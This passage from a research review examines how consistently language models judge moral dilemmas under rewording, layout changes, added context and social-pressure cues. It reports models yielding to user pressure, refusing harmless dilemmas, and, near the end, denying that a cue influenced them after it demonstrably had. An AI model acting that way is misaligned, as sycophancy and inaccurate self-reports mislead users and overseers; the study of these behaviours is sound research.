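Huang also measured the models' stances by asking them to rate how acceptable each course of action was, rather than asking yes-or-no questions. He expressed the result on a scale from −1 (against the course that cost-benefit reasoning favours) to 1 (for it). The models largely agreed on some dilemmas. On one labelled "Rwanda", from a set based on historical events, 22 of the 23 configurations opposed the cost-benefit course, with scores from −0.16 to −0.99. People were more divided, and about 40% chose it. The exception among the models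 was Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.99. Its explanations and free-text answers favoured the same course, so it had not misread the scale. Yet on the "Robin Hood" dilemma it scored −0.98, in line with every other model. On a dilemma about medicine, the models disagreed more widely, with scores from −0.50 to 0.67.

Results on the trolley cases are similarly mixed. Himmelreich tested four OpenAI models, some of them reasoning models, under several wordings. All four converged on the utilitarian answer when asked whether pulling the lever was permissible, rather than what the user should do. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models gave utilitarian answers more often than the others, but they still often refused or rejected the push. The familiar difference between the two cases is therefore weaker in these models but still present.

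Two broader surveys seem to disagree about whether models are becoming more alike, but their results are compatible. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a questionnaire based on Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. It found that models relied on different concerns from one another and from a representative human sample, and that these differences grew as models became more capable. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that larger models varied less in how closely their choices matched people's. Two models can be equally close to the human average but differ from it in opposite directions, so similar scores for agreement with people do not show that models share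 a moral outlook.

### Memorised dilemmas and refusal habits

Training may have fixed a leaning that many models share, since developers use overlapping text and similar methods. That overlap also means that thirteen models are not thirteen independent observations. Alternatively, the models may have memorised standard answers to famous dilemmas, or they may all tend to decline anything that sounds dangerous.

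Models may well have memorised the trolley cases, which appear in many textbooks alongside the verdicts most people give. A model could repeat those verdicts even if it had no tendency to judge unfamiliar cases the same way. Huang accepts that his models had probably seen some of his dilemmas in training. The Reddit cases are less well known, but they come from public posts, so models may have seen them too.

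Marraffini and colleagues partly tested whether models were just recalling answers to the original nine statements. GPT-4 drafted 110 new statements modelled on those nine, and 90 remained after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. For nine models, the researchers compared the average scores on the new and old statements, separately for beneficence and harm. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than one point on the seven-point scale. The models were therefore not just recalling answers, but since the new statements imitate the old ones, the models may still have learned a stock response to sentences of that type.

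The answers to Lee and colleagues' paired scenarios are harder to explain by memory. A model that had memorised the verdict that the deer should be put down would answer "yes" in the first version, telling the friend to proceed, and "no" in the second, choosing not to interfere. Remembering a verdict about the outcome cannot by itself produce "no" both times, although a model might still associate the story with the word "no".

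The most direct evidence is Study 4 of Cheung and colleagues, which compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned for chat, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and "no" biases. If the biases came from dilemmas in the pretraining text, the pretrained model should have shown them too. Pretrained models are bad at answering questions, so erratic answers could have hidden a bias, but Centaur was trained to answer questions of this kind and also lacked the biases. However, Centaur's training data recorded human choices, so it would be expected to resemble people, who show no clear "no" bias. The comparison therefore suggests that the content of chat fine-tuning matters, not just further training, though it covers only one model family.

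Refusal habits explain some apparent moral leanings, as Himmelreich showed for GPT-4o on the lever case. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when the public version of ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet said that as an AI it had no moral preferences, the experimenters told it to choose one of the options. The resulting choice may partly reflect the caution behind the original refusal.

Outright refusal does not explain the "no" bias in Huang's data. Refusals made up about 4% of his trials, and most concerned two veterinary dilemmas that he left out of his main analysis. The largest biases occurred in models that refused less than 1% of the time, while models that frequently refused had small biases. Refusals also differed between developers and could depend on reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no usable rating for the veterinary dilemmas, while GPT-5.5 rated them every time. Claude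 Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of 480 requests to rate these dilemmas when its extended reasoning was off, and none when Huang gave it a fixed reasoning budget.

Caution could still influence a model that does not refuse, because when the only permitted replies are "yes" and "no", "no" is the closest thing to declining. If so, the bias should be strongest in the most harmful scenarios. Lee and colleagues tested this indirectly while checking their method of choosing scenarios. Picking the scenarios with the most types of harm or rule-breaking raised the omission rate by only about 2 to 5 percentage points over a random selection, while picking those on which the five simulated philosophers disagreed raised it by 9 to 12 points. Contested scenarios thus increased inaction more than harmful ones did, which fits Huang's formula, where the form of the question has the most influence when the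 model's stance is weak. The everyday Reddit dilemmas also count against caution as the explanation, since a safety filter would not normally block advice about helping a roommate.

Neither rival explanation accounts for the whole pattern, and for Llama 3.1 there is good evidence that chat fine-tuning introduced it. Prompting can still change how often omission bias appears. Lee and colleagues tested four prompt changes on the first eight models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the average omission rate from 30% to 14%, and asking the model to state a moral principle first cut it to 21%. Asking the model to argue against its initial answer raised the rate to 40%, and asking it to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised it to 57%.

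Some of the improvement was illusory. With step-by-step reasoning, the models answered "yes" both times in 14% of pairs, up from 6%, so the share with a consistent outcome rose only from 64% to 72%. Individual models could also move in the opposite direction to the average. Asking for a moral principle reduced omission bias in most of the eight models but raised it from 49% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B.

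## Whether judgments survive rewording of the same question

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, set the standard that a moral adviser should give the same advice on the same issue. People often fail to meet it because morally irrelevant differences in the description of a case can lead them to contradictory judgments. The standard is harder to apply to models than it sounds, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and two questions that look like rewordings of each other may differ in meaning.

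### A "utilitarian turn" under four wordings

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that OpenAI's models gave more utilitarian answers as their logical ability grew. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model. Their prompt named the dilemma without describing it ("You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?") and asked for only Yes or No and the number of people who would die. Over 1,000 requests, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man, while o1-mini endorsed it 40.1% of the time.

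Pfeffer and colleagues called this a "utilitarian turn". They wondered whether logically stronger models tend to judge by adding up benefits and harms because respect for personal rights is harder to put into practice. They acknowledged that they had not varied their prompts, and called for research that would.

Himmelreich responded to the call in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he tested two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which do not reason before answering. He first repeated the original prompts 1,000 times per model. He then tried four wordings, 100 times each: the original, the same prompt with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No", a full description of the case instead of its name, and a version asking whether the act is "morally permissible". The table shows the percentage of answers that endorsed the sacrifice, with the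 percentage of outright refusals in parentheses where it exceeded 5%.

| Case and model | Original | Answers reversed | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14 (21) | 14 (25) | 100 | 99 |
| Lever: GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3 | 86 (12) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
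| Footbridge: GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 |

In the lever case of the trolley problem, GPT-4o looked reluctant only when the prompt both named the case and asked what the user should do. So the contrast Pfeffer and colleagues found between an undecided GPT-4o and a utilitarian reasoning model depended on their prompt.

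Their footbridge result held up better. The reasoning models endorsed pushing more often than GPT-4o under every wording, though o3-mini's rate ranged from 2% to 71%. GPT-4o answered No at least 97% of the time under all four of Himmelreich's wordings. Since a new wording could reverse another of GPT-4o's verdicts, its style is hard to describe as simply stable or unstable.

In another version of the question, Himmelreich asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, specifying that Yes meant leaving it alone. GPT-4o mini answered Yes 91% of the time, contradicting its earlier answers, while o3-mini always answered No, consistent with its earlier verdict. GPT-4o mini does not agree to everything, since it usually answered that users should not push the man, but its near-perfect utilitarian score on the lever question is weak evidence of how it weighs lives.

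### How refusals imitated a moral stance

Under the original footbridge wording, GPT-4o endorsed pushing in 0% of answers and o3-mini in 2%. GPT-4o answered No 97% of the time, while o3-mini answered No 12% of the time and refused in nearly all the other cases, so comparing only their endorsement rates would wrongly make them look equally deontological. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini stopped refusing and mostly favoured pushing.

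Dropping the refusals does not solve the problem. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed o1-mini's footbridge refusals, a third of its replies, to restrictions on violent content. They left these refusals out of their chart, which raised the model's endorsement rate from 40% to about 60%. This assumes that the model would have given the same mix of answers to the requests it refused as to the rest. Himmelreich's data give a reason to doubt that. When he put "No" before "Yes", o3-mini's refusals fell from 86% to 52%, and the replies that replaced them were all No. When he described the case, refusals vanished and most replies were Yes. The answers that replaced refusals therefore depended on how he worded the question.

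The refusal rate also depends on how researchers define a refusal. Of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies to the lever question, 436 used the language of refusal, but 299 of those went on to discuss the dilemma. Under Pfeffer and colleagues' scheme, which Himmelreich followed, those 299 count as "other" and the refusal rate is 14%. Under a stricter scheme that counts all 436 as refusals, it is 44%. The Yes and No rates are the same under both schemes.

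One result in Himmelreich's supplementary material complicates his view that GPT-4o's low score on the lever came from a safety reaction. When he asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o never refused, yet it answered No 59% of the time and Yes only 38%. It may have taken "you" to mean itself and answered about what an AI should do. But a model with a settled view in favour of pulling would probably not answer this way, and safety refusals cannot explain the result. Of his lever results, this one best supports the view that models have no stable style.

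### The same prompt nine days later

On March 5, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 30.3% of the 1,000 answers Himmelreich collected, and the rate barely changed between the start and end of the session. On March 14, he sent the identical prompt to the same dated version of the model, and it endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of 100 answers, a bigger drop than chance would normally produce. Pfeffer and colleagues had recorded 41.5% with that version.

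Most of the decline came from an increase in replies that avoided the question. These made up 28% of the answers Pfeffer and colleagues collected, 49% of the March 5 answers and 69% of the March 14 answers. Among the clear answers, 57%, 59% and 45% favoured pulling, though the last figure is based on only 31 replies. The drift is good evidence that GPT-4o became less willing to answer, but not that its verdict changed.

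A company can alter a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists several ways, including new software for running the model, techniques that make it cheaper to run, and changes to hidden instructions that precede the user's prompt. With each reply, OpenAI returns a code that identifies the system configuration, but Himmelreich did not record the codes and so cannot check whether a change to its filtering software caused the drop.

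Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can redirect to an updated model. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. The study did not measure verdicts on dilemmas, but anyone repeating a moral survey under such a name could be testing a different model without knowing it.

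Some models drift less. Huang repeated identical prompts after a gap and compared the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna matched its earlier answers only 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, but its average stance moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed over seven weeks while its name stayed the same.

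Researchers therefore need to test different wordings at the same time, or they could mistake drift for an effect of wording. Himmelreich tested his four wordings on one day, so the nine-day drop does not explain why describing the case raised GPT-4o's rate from 14% to 100%.

### Retelling everyday conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) on 2,939 posts from early 2025 on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, rather than on trolley problems, for which models may have stock replies. For each post, the models decided whether the fault lay with the writer, the other party, both or nobody, or said they needed more information.

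A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made surface edits and point-of-view edits to each post. The surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. The point-of-view edits retold the story either as a first-person dilemma with no references to Reddit or as a third-person account of "the main person". A verdict on an edited post counted as a flip if it differed from the same model's majority verdict over three runs of the original.

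| Model | Three runs of the original not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the first column as a noise floor and conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more than rerunning the same question did. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits. Three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than a single new run has to differ from their majority, so noise alone should produce fewer flips than the first column suggests. Even so, GPT-4.1's flip rate after surface edits was nearly double its noise floor. Surface edits probably do change a few verdicts, though more than nine in ten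 stayed the same.

Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect, which noise cannot explain. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person ones flipped 21.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed.

Flips were more common in cases where the model was already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original posts fifteen times each and measured how much the verdicts varied. When a model's runs nearly all agreed, a rewrite had a predicted 15% to 25% chance of flipping its verdict, depending on the model. When the runs varied considerably, the chance was 35% to 55%. The correlation between variation and flips was modest, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so prior uncertainty only partly explains the flips.

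Stability also depended on the kind of verdict. Only 8.9% of verdicts against the other party flipped, compared with 50.6% of those that blamed everyone. Verdicts that nobody was at fault also flipped often, although the paper gives two different rates for them, 30.2% and 54.0%. It makes sense that shared blame and no blame would be the least stable, since a small shift in how the model sees either person is enough to change the answer. The changes often mattered to the person asking, as 58% of all flips moved the writer from blamed to cleared or the reverse.

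This pattern only partly supports the view that models have no stable style of moral reasoning. If the wording produced the verdicts, clear cases should have flipped about as often as close ones, and they flipped less. Still, people tend to ask for advice about close cases, so a model that is steady only on clear ones may be unreliable where users most need it.

### Which rewordings keep the question the same

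A change of answer counts as inconsistency only if both wordings mean the same thing. "Should I pull the lever?" and "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" are different questions, because a person who believes that pulling is allowed but not required can answer No to the first and Yes to the second. In the footbridge case, 7% of GPT-4o mini's answers said the user should push, and 92% said pushing is permissible. These answers are logically compatible for the same reason, though the resulting position is strange.

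This explanation does not apply to GPT-4o's answers on the lever. Its endorsement rose to 100% when Himmelreich described the case and still asked "Should I pull the lever?" However, "The Trolley Problem" can refer to many variants, and some of GPT-4o's replies asked which one the user meant. The description specified the variant and stated what would happen if the user did nothing, so part of the increase could be a sensible response to a clearer question.

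Recommending an act while calling it impermissible would be a contradiction, because nobody should do something impermissible. o3 came close to this when it told users to push the man in 43% of answers to a prompt that described the footbridge case, but called pushing permissible in only 9% of answers to a prompt that just named the case. Himmelreich did not ask the permissibility question with the full description, so it is unclear whether o3 would contradict itself when given the same description for both questions.

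Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a change of narrator can also alter morally relevant information. Neutral third-person prose, for example, removes many clues to whether the writer is defensive, remorseful or fair to the other side. In one of their examples, a casual account of an ex who gave the writer "his old gaming chair" becomes a stiff report in which "their partner" gave it to "the main person". At least three of the four models changed their verdict. The facts are nearly the same, but the rewrite drops the ex's gender and the writer's tone, and "partner" does not mean quite the same as "ex".

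Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts covering every kind of edit and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. One reviewer flagged unintended changes in 19 of the posts, and the other flagged them in 8.

The viewpoint edits altered the question as well as the story. For the original posts, models used the forum's labels to judge whether the writer was "the asshole", but for the retellings they judged who was "at fault" or "in the wrong". A person can be at fault for an honest mistake without being an asshole. The 24.3% flip rate therefore combines the effects of a new voice, a new question and new answer labels. It shows that a verdict on one version of a story may not hold for another, but it overstates how often verdicts change when the question stays the same.

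### Changing only the layout

Changing the prompt's layout is a cleaner test because it leaves the story unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva usually asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. In one variation they asked for the explanation first, and in another they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

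Moving the instructions, which seems the least relevant of these changes to the question of who was at fault, flipped 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 39% of GPT-4.1's. For GPT-4.1, that was ten times the rate at which its verdicts varied over repeated runs. GPT-4.1 was also the most consistent of the four models on repeated runs and the least affected by a change of viewpoint, so stability in one respect did not guarantee stability in another.

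Over a larger set of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, only 67.6% of verdicts matched across the structured layouts, so about a third differed, compared with 4% to 13% when the same prompt was repeated. But this set had equal numbers of posts from each of four verdict categories, so half of it came from the two less stable ones, shared blame and no blame. In the full collection, more than half of verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable category, so agreement on a typical post would probably be higher.

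Giving the models only the post, with no instructions or answer labels, changed 55% of verdicts. That figure is less reliable because another model had to sort the free-form replies into the five categories, and its labels matched those of two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. It agreed with them much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the writer. Without the instructions, the share of replies blaming only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Across all the layout changes, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the writer to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. Layout strongly influenced the verdicts, as the no-stable-style view predicts, but the answers were not arbitrary, because the changes were usually in the same direction.

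The problem persisted in models that reason before answering. Four reasoning models flipped 19.4% of their verdicts on the same 1,200 posts, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. In contrast, o3-mini had answered Yes to the lever question every time under all four of Himmelreich's main wordings. This difference is less surprising given how many of the Reddit posts were close calls.

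In a weaker model, the layout of a question can override its moral content entirely. Oh and Demberg repeated an experiment in which Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, chose whom a self-driving car should spare. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. The new answers showed no moral leaning, because the model almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer.

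Newer models do better but remain sensitive to order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong broke a different moral principle, such as those against physical harm or disloyalty. They worked out each model's ranking of seven principles from its choices, using six sets of examples that differed in severity.

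Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even two neighbouring principles trading places counted as a change, but some changes were large. In one set, physical harm went from the worst wrong in Grok's ranking to the second least serious. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with the same result in three of its six sets. Wasson and colleagues ran all five models with reasoning turned off and read the choice from the probabilities of the first word, so the rankings might be steadier if the models reasoned first. They also note that people show similar reversals.

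This instability disappeared when Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices over all six sets and both orders. Four of the five models then produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least serious. Most people in an earlier study also put physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for three of those models, including GPT-5.2, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

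Averaging over both orders is a reasonable way to remove the effect of order, and it is part of the measure that Scherrer and colleagues proposed for moral beliefs. If that is the aim, Wasson and colleagues go too far in calling the pooled ranking an artefact. Physical harm also came first or second in 28 of the 36 separate cases where a model's choices formed a ranking, so the top of the pooled ranking reflects a real pattern in those choices. But the pooled ranking is a poor guide to how a model will answer one person who asks a question in one order.

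### A steady leaning behind unsteady answers

Huang's experiments provide the strongest evidence against the view that models have no stable style of moral reasoning. He asked models to rate acceptability in 24 equivalent ways, varying the numerical scale, its direction and the wording. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across these versions. But the form of a yes-or-no question could shift its answers by as much as 0.9.

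Huang then removed the answer options and asked the models to state their decision in their own words. Models from two developers read the replies and recorded which course each one favoured. They agreed on 99.3% of replies, and never recorded opposite decisions when both found a clear commitment. The free-text decisions correlated strongly with the same model's ratings (median 0.87), so the two ways of asking gave much the same results. The yes-or-no answers diverged mostly on dilemmas where the ratings showed the model to be nearly indifferent.

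If a model's sensitivity to wording is a stable trait, it should be predictable on new dilemmas. Huang tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. Before looking at its yes-or-no answers to ten new dilemmas, he predicted that the effect of the answer word would average −0.44, with negative numbers meaning a shift towards "no". The observed average was −0.49. For the effect of the option's position, he predicted −0.37 and observed −0.32, although reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have come closer. His predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The overall size of the effect carried over to new dilemmas, but he could not reliably predict which verdicts it would change.

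Huang kept the text of each story fixed, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote their stories but also changed the answer labels. Rewriting each story while keeping Huang's rating scales fixed would show whether the leaning depends on the moral situation or on how the story is worded.

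## Whether added context and social pressure change judgments

A model should give the same answer when a question is reworded, but new information can justify a different answer, so some changes of verdict show good judgment. For example, a model has reason to judge a theft less harshly if it learns that the thief stole a drug to save a child's life, but not if the user would just like to hear the thief defended.

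Relevant context and social pressure are not always easy to tell apart. A senior doctor's view about which patient to treat first could be useful evidence or mere pressure, depending on what the doctor knows. But the distinction matters for interpreting the experiments, because a model that never changed its verdict would do well on tests of pressure and badly on tests of relevant context.

### Outcomes, suffering and family ties

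Sauter and Schirmer tested context that plausibly matters. They took high-ambiguity scenarios from MoralChoice, where one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. After checking the variations by hand, they had 302 scenarios with 269 outcome variations, 138 emotional ones and 178 relational ones. In every version of the example below, the choice is between killing a gang's leader and refusing to.

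| Version | The hostage case |
|---|---|
| Plain | A gang is holding a group of hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them |
| Outcome | Adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotional | Adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help on a recording |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" |

They measured the effect of a variation as the change in the probability of breaking the rule:

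shift(x) = p(a* | Z(v(x))) − p(a* | Z(x))

Here x is the plain scenario, v(x) is the variation, a* is the action that breaks the rule, and Z means that both probabilities are averages over the same six question forms. If a model chose to kill the leader in 20% of its answers to the plain version and 32% of its answers to the family version, the shift would be 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

In the plain scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule, with a median probability of breaking it below 0.5. Added context moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, typically by 5 to 15 points. On average, outcomes had the largest effect, followed by emotional descriptions and then relationships, but the effects varied by model. Outcomes moved Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, by 17.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 5.3, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotional descriptions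 and relationships than to outcomes. These runs had reasoning turned off. Turning it on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the average shifts by no more than 1.5 points, except that the effect of outcomes on Qwen3-8B fell from 17.5 to 11.6 points.

To test whether added context has less effect on models that rarely break rules, Sauter and Schirmer fitted a line predicting each model's average rate of rule-breaking with context from its rate without it. A slope of 1 would mean that context moves strict and lenient models by the same amount, and a slope below 1 that it moves strict models more. The slopes were 1.07 for outcomes, 0.87 for emotion and 0.89 for relationships. On the line for outcomes, a model that breaks the rule 30% of the time in plain scenarios would move by 9.1 percentage points, and one that starts at 50% would move by 10.5.

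Sauter and Schirmer conclude that sensitivity to context is independent of a model's starting point, since all three 95% confidence intervals include 1. But with only 22 models, the intervals are wide. The interval for emotion runs from 0.72 to 1.02, so strict models may move noticeably more than lenient ones. It is safer to conclude that a strict default did not protect a model from the effect of context.

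A model can also become more willing to break the rule without becoming more utilitarian. The outcome variation does push towards utilitarianism, because it adds benefits to the total. The relational variation, if anything, pushes away from utilitarian impartiality, since a model that would kill the leader for its user's family but not for strangers now favours some people over others. A single measure of rule-breaking combines these two changes.

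A more serious gap, which Sauter and Schirmer partly acknowledge, is that every variation favours breaking the rule and none adds a morally irrelevant detail for comparison. Perhaps any extra sentence would have made the models less likely to uphold the rule. The relational results count against this, because that variation mostly swaps a few words and adds little length, yet it also changed the models' judgments. Still, without variations that favour keeping the rule, the experiment can't show whether the models weigh context evenly or just relax the rule when a prompt offers a reason to break it.

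### The same context put to people

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any scenario. Their judgments shifted in the same direction as the models', by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for outcomes. The models' average effects ranked in the reverse order, but the confidence intervals for the three human figures overlap heavily. Sauter and Schirmer told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have weakened the effect of outcomes. Most participants were under 35 and from Europe.

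Models that agreed with people in the plain scenarios did not necessarily respond to context as people did. GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement, matching the human preference in 65% of plain scenarios. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on Mistral 7B, matched it in only 35%, but outcomes and emotion tended to shift its judgments most in the scenarios where they shifted people's most (correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, respectively). Twenty scenarios are too few to rank models this way, but they show why a benchmark that compares only plain verdicts could miss differences in what changes models' judgments.

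In some cases, the models' judgments hardly changed. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, all three variations shifted people's judgments a lot but the models' very little. When the emotional version stressed the agony of someone seeking help to die, people's judgments also shifted but most models' did not. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that training to follow instructions explains the first result and safety training the second. They did not test either explanation, but the trained-disposition view would predict a few stable judgments among many that shift.

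### Turning sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control the effect of context by activation steering in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the plain and varied versions of each scenario and took the difference. For each kind of context, they averaged these differences into a single direction, giving more weight to scenarios in which the context had made the model more likely to break the rule. They then added a multiple of that direction, between −5 and 5, to the model's activations while it processed 32 held-out scenarios.

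Each extra unit raised the shift by 2.2 points for outcomes, 2.6 for emotion and 1.7 for relationships. Steering at full strength lowered the model's scores by 1 to 3 points on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics. Steering increased the effects of all three kinds of context more than system prompts that told the model to heed them. It also reduced the effects of emotion and relationships more than prompts that told the model to disregard them, but the prompt reduced the effect of outcomes more.

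It is less clear that the edit controls sensitivity to context itself. If it did, the strongest reduction should bring the shift to about zero. Instead, the shift went from about 2 points to about −11 on the fitted line for emotion, so the steered model followed the rule more often than the unsteered model did with no emotional description. Adding the same direction to plain scenarios also made the model break more rules. Both results would make sense if the edit changed the model's general willingness to break rules. The weighting towards scenarios where that willingness rose makes this explanation more likely.

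### Pressure in both directions

Blandfort and colleagues studied cues that mostly should not affect a model's judgments. They asked each question without a cue and with each of two matched cues, one for each option. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning. Most of the seven kinds of cue were single sentences, such as a claim that a survey favoured one group, a statement of the user's own preference, or "It would make me really happy if you favored" that group. The role-play cue told the model that it belonged to one of the groups. The longest cue gave three worked examples, formatted as if the model had already answered them.

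The researchers used three sets of questions. The first was a triage task about which of two groups to save from death, where the groups differed in size and in age, sex, wealth, nationality or handedness. The second came from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. One example is whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, with no evidence either way. The third, DailyDilemmas, contains everyday conflicts such as whether to play a decisive football match while injured. In this set, the cues favoured a value, such as courage, without naming an option.

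| Question set | Average shift from a cue | Average change on rerunning without a cue | Neutral cases that yielded more to one side | Significant shifts that went against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 44.4% | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 8.8% | 0.2% |

The cues therefore changed answers far more than chance did. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose older people for a flattering description 47% of the time without a cue, but 2% or 95% of the time with a sentence saying that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour one group or the other.

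The fourth column covers cases where the model chose the two options about equally often without a cue, and so would have seemed impartial on an ordinary test. In about 40% of such cases on triage and BBQ, one cue moved the model significantly more than its opposite did. Some of these results will be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests. Correcting for this lowers the triage figure only to 43.0%, but lowers the BBQ figure to 28.6%. The DailyDilemmas figure is harder to compare because its options stand for different values, and an even split between them has no clear meaning.

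### A neutral answer that hides a leaning

In a small pilot, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, which of two queues to treat first after a disaster. Patients in one queue had come by private ambulance from a residential community called Crestwood Hills, and those in the other had walked over from a bus terminal. Some prompts ended with the statement that the chief of emergency medicine preferred one of the queues.

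| Prompt | Chose the bus-terminal patients | Chose the ambulance patients |
|---|---|---|
| No preference stated | 47% | 53% |
| The chief prefers the bus-terminal patients | 81% | 19% |
| The chief prefers the ambulance patients | 88% | 12% |

The model looked even-handed until someone expressed a preference. After that it favoured the bus-terminal patients, whichever queue the chief preferred.

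Blandfort and colleagues measure a cue's effect by the change in the log-odds of the option it favours, because a few percentage points mean more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. The calculation for each cue is:

towards the bus-terminal patients: ln(0.81/0.19) − ln(0.47/0.53) = 1.57

towards the ambulance patients: ln(0.12/0.88) − ln(0.53/0.47) = −2.11

A positive number means the model moved with the cue, and a negative number means it moved against it. The gap between the two numbers is 3.68, while a model that responded equally to both cues would have a gap of 0.

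The pilot was small, but the main experiment contains similar cases. Without a cue, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off saved men and women about equally often. It did the same when told it was male, but when told it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time.

Unequal responses to opposing cues can be desirable, for example when models move away from a stereotype more readily than towards it. On BBQ questions about which person fitted an unflattering description, the models picked the low-income person 68% of the time. Cues favouring the high-income person as the answer cut this to 49%, while cues reinforcing the stereotype raised it only to 71%.

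### Shifts against the cue, and denials

Some models moved against cues much more often than others. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 did so in about three quarters of its significant shifts on both triage and BBQ, whereas DeepSeek almost never did. Blandfort and colleagues often found remarks about fairness or discrimination in the written reasoning of models that moved against a cue. The hospital result might therefore reflect a tendency to avoid favouring people who look wealthy, which appears only when someone proposes favouring them. But simply ignoring an unfair request would have left GPT-5.2 near 47%, and it went to 88%.

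On the triage task, when a model already favoured one group, cues pushing it towards the other group backfired in 26.1% of significant shifts, compared with 13.1% for cues supporting its existing preference. A user who tried to correct a model's bias with a single sentence would therefore sometimes have made it worse.

The researchers then asked models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and, if so, whether it had. In 78% of the trials sampled from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue and said it had made no difference. DeepSeek, however, said the cue had affected its choice in 92% of its few such trials.

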